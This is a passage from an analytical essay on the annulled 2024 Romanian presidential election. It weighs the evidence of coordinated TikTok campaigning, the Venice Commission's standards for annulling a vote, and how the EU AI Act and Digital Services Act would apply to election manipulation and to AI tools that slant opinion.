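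*The Foreign Censorship Threat, Part II* (2026), a staff report by the Republican majority of the US House Judiciary Committee, drew on internal documents subpoenaed from TikTok. It concluded that the European Union had interfered in the Romanian election and Russia had not, according to Ernst (2026), in *US report accuses European Commission of interference in 2024 Romanian elections*. The European Commission called the allegations "pure nonsense" (Nuttall, 2026, *US Republicans accuse European Commission of election interference*). The documents are useful evidence of what TikTok told the authorities, but TikTok's failure to find Russian involvement doesn't prove there was none.

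Even the signs of coordination are open to interpretation. A policy brief from EPDE (2026), a network of election observers, lists as signs accounts that suddenly become more active together and post the same messages at the same times, but describes the definitions as incomplete and constantly changing. Volunteers following instructions on Telegram can produce the same pattern as paid accounts.

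Romanians still have no official account of who intervened or how the intervention affected the vote, according to Adevărul's *Ziua care a despărţit România în tabere total opuse* (2026). By December 3, 2026, President Nicușor Dan had missed or abandoned at least six deadlines for a promised report. The nationalist party AUR, whose leader George Simion finished fourth in the 2024 vote, published its own report of more than 430 pages opposing the annulment (Antipa, *Raport AUR despre alegerile anulate*, 2026).

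### How much proof each decision needs

A scientist without a control group can decline to draw a conclusion, but a court facing a deadline must either uphold an election result or annul it. The Venice Commission, which advises the Council of Europe on constitutional law, set two general conditions for annulment in its *Urgent Report on the Cancellation of Election Results by Constitutional Courts* (2025), without judging the Romanian facts. A court must clearly establish significant irregularities, and they must be serious enough that they may have influenced the outcome. The Commission says the threshold should be high, but that demanding proof of an actual effect on the result would go too far.

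Countries require different levels of proof for the second condition. The Venice Commission lists Norway and Romania among the countries where the judge must find it more likely than not that the irregularities affected the result. Estonia and Serbia allow annulment if an effect is possible. Austria's Constitutional Court annulled a presidential run-off in 2016 without evidence of intentional fraud, because its case law requires only that someone broke a rule meant to prevent manipulation.

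The campaign quite plausibly changed who came second in the Romanian election, because only 2,740 votes separated second place from third. It is much less certain that the campaign put Georgescu in the run-off. Dobrescu's summary of the ruling does not distinguish between these two effects or estimate how many votes were affected.

The Venice Commission also holds that courts must not rely solely on classified intelligence, because the public can't check it. It says a court that acts on its own initiative must state its evidence and explain why it believes the outcome may have changed. Romania's president had declassified the intelligence notes but had not published the evidence behind them. *Venice Commission*, an analysis by the Romanian human rights group APADOR-CH, argues that the annulment violated the report's procedural standards. Verfassungsblog's *The Second Round that Wasn’t* (2024)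 calls the ruling "extreme and deeply concerning" and asks what had changed in the four days since the Court upheld the same result.

According to the Venice Commission, annulling an election must also do less harm than accepting a flawed result. A simple model expresses this rule. Let p be the probability that manipulation changed the result, H the harm of leaving a false result in place, and C the harm of cancelling the vote. Cancelling is justified when

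p × H > C, or p > C / H

If annulling an election does half as much harm as letting a false result stand, the court needs to be more than 50% sure that the result is false. If a precaution would prevent the same harm while doing only a thousandth as much, a probability above 0.1% is enough to justify it. Nobody can measure these harms exactly, but comparing them explains why the same evidence can justify an inquiry without justifying an annulment.

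| Decision | What the decision-maker has to establish | Romanian example |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific finding | A difference from a comparison group that chance is unlikely to explain | None |
| Criminal conviction | That a particular person committed the offence, beyond reasonable doubt | Charges against Peșchir |
| Annulment | Significant irregularities that may have affected the outcome | Ruling of December 6, 2024 |
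| Regulator's finding | That a platform failed to assess or reduce a risk | Commission's case against TikTok |
| Precaution | A plausible risk and a measure that does little harm if the risk isn't real | Meetings with platforms before a vote |

The European Commission opened its case against TikTok on December 17, 2024. It is examining whether TikTok properly dealt with the risks of coordinated manipulation, automated accounts and paid political content, and whether it considered Romania's language and regional conditions, so a finding against TikTok would not show that the campaign changed the Romanian result. TikTok could be fined up to 6% of its annual global turnover. Gândul's *TikTok riscă o amendă uriașă după alegerile prezidențiale din România* reports that in October 2026 a Commission spokesman said officials were still requesting information and that evidence from later elections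 was feeding into the case. Sîrbu's (2026) *UE acuză TikTok că încalcă regulile europene cu efectul „vizuină de iepure”* reports that in November 2026 the EU separately accused TikTok of breaking EU rules through the "rabbit hole" effect.

### Intent, harm and risk in EU law

Article 5 of the AI Act bans AI systems that use "subliminal techniques beyond a person's consciousness or purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques". The ban applies only if the technique has "the objective, or the effect of materially distorting the behaviour" of people by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The technique must also lead them to take "a decision that they would not have otherwise taken", in a way that causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm.

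To apply the Act's ban to a vote, a regulator would therefore have to show how people would have voted without the AI system. The regulator would also have to argue that a changed vote is a significant harm, although the Act's preamble refers to effects on health and financial interests. Autocomplete that shifts writers' opinions without their noticing comes close to the banned techniques, but its makers could dispute both that it affected decisions and that it caused significant harm.

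Annex III of the AI Act lists high-risk systems, which the Act allows if their developers meet requirements such as bias testing and risk management. The list includes systems "intended to be used for influencing the outcome of an election or referendum" or people's voting behaviour. It excludes systems whose output voters never see directly, such as software for organising a campaign.

Article 34 of the Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms and search engines to assess the risks from the design and use of their services, including "any actual or foreseeable negative effects on civic discourse and electoral processes". Article 35 requires them to reduce the risks they find. The Commission suspects TikTok of breaching both articles, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission opens formal proceedings against TikTok on election risks*.

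| Rule | Is intent required? | Is harm required? |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 5 | No, an effect is enough, though some of the banned techniques must be purposeful | Yes, or a reasonable likelihood of significant harm |
| AI Act, Annex III | Yes, influencing votes must be the system's intended use | No |
| Digital Services Act, Article 34 | No | No, a foreseeable risk is enough |

Tsirtsis and his colleagues, who found the slant in AI edits and in Grok's explanations of posts, argue in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* that such bias is "problematic" but legal. Annex III doesn't cover a button for polishing posts, because companies don't offer it in order to influence votes. The edits aren't necessarily false, so judges might not class them as disinformation or as a systemic risk under Article 34. The researchers think the AI Act could apply if someone showed that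 the design choices behind the bias changed people's opinions or votes.

They are right about the gap in Annex III, and even proof of a causal link might not close it. An experiment could prove that an editing tool moves opinions without proving that its maker intended it to influence votes. Their doubts about Article 34 are less convincing, because the article covers foreseeable effects as well as actual ones. A platform with evidence that its editing tool consistently favours one side could reasonably be required to assess the effect on public debate. Requiring a causal link first would also be circular, because the platform holds most of the data needed to establish one. The courts have not settled how far Article 34 extends to this kind of bias.

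### The argument over acting before proof

The Romanian case is relevant to both sides of the "evidence dilemma", the choice between acting too early and acting too late. Those who favour acting early argue that requiring full proof amounts to deciding to do nothing. An election takes weeks, while proving a small effect on votes can require a study with millions of participants. Companies that hold the evidence also have little reason to provide it quickly if regulators can't act without it.

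The Romanian case largely supports this argument. If the Court had waited for a full account of the campaign, the run-off would have gone ahead, and two years later the country would still have been waiting. The Commission's investigation has also lasted about two years. Romania Insider's *European Commission still investigating TikTok’s interference in Romania’s cancelled 2024 elections* (2026) quotes two Romanian members of the European Parliament who called this slowness "a danger to democracy". *TikTok and the Romanian elections* (Albert, 2024) contrasts the slow analysis of systemic risks with the "politically charged scramble" that follows a crisis. In Romania, the scramble produced an annulment within days, without the careful evidence that would have justified it.

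Critics of early action reply that weak signals are easy to abuse. A government that fears losing could call an opponent's online popularity suspicious and ask a court to step in. The Venice Commission guards against this by stating that success in online campaigning doesn't by itself show that a candidate broke the rules. Ciolacu, who welcomed the annulment, was both the prime minister and the candidate who had just missed the run-off. This gave opponents of the ruling a reason to suspect that he had influenced the Court, though it isn't evidence that he did, and the Court ruled unanimously. The discovery that a mainstream party's money had helped promote Georgescu made the official story even harder to defend.

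The annulment may also have damaged trust. Adevărul reports that confidence in institutions has eroded since 2024 and that supporters and opponents of the ruling disagree about what happened. But this claim also needs a comparison with what would have happened without the annulment. Trust might have fallen anyway if Georgescu had become president and evidence of undeclared payments had emerged afterwards. We can't tell from the two years since the ruling which would have done more damage.

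Before its 2024 elections, Romania could have asked the Commission to arrange a meeting with TikTok and the other large platforms. Slovakia, Luxembourg, Slovenia, Austria and Ireland asked for such meetings before their votes, according to *România a cerut târziu reuniune cu giganții IT, prin intermediul CE* (Lefterescu, 2026). Romania asked only on November 26, two days after Georgescu's victory. An earlier meeting might not have stopped the campaign, but it would have taken very little effort and would not have required a finding that the campaign had changed anyone's vote.

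Enforcing the rules on campaign money would also have required less proof than showing that voters were persuaded. Investigators can trace a payment to an influencer without knowing whether any follower changed their mind. A court would still have to decide who was responsible for the payment, which can be difficult, as with the PNL's money, and whether the breach was serious enough to affect the result. Such checks are most useful during a campaign, when officials can label an advertisement or ask TikTok to remove a fake account without cancelling anyone's vote. In the five weeks before the repeat election of May 2025, Democracy Reporting International's *323 murky accounts and one denied candidacy* identified 323 TikTok accounts that impersonated candidates or parties.
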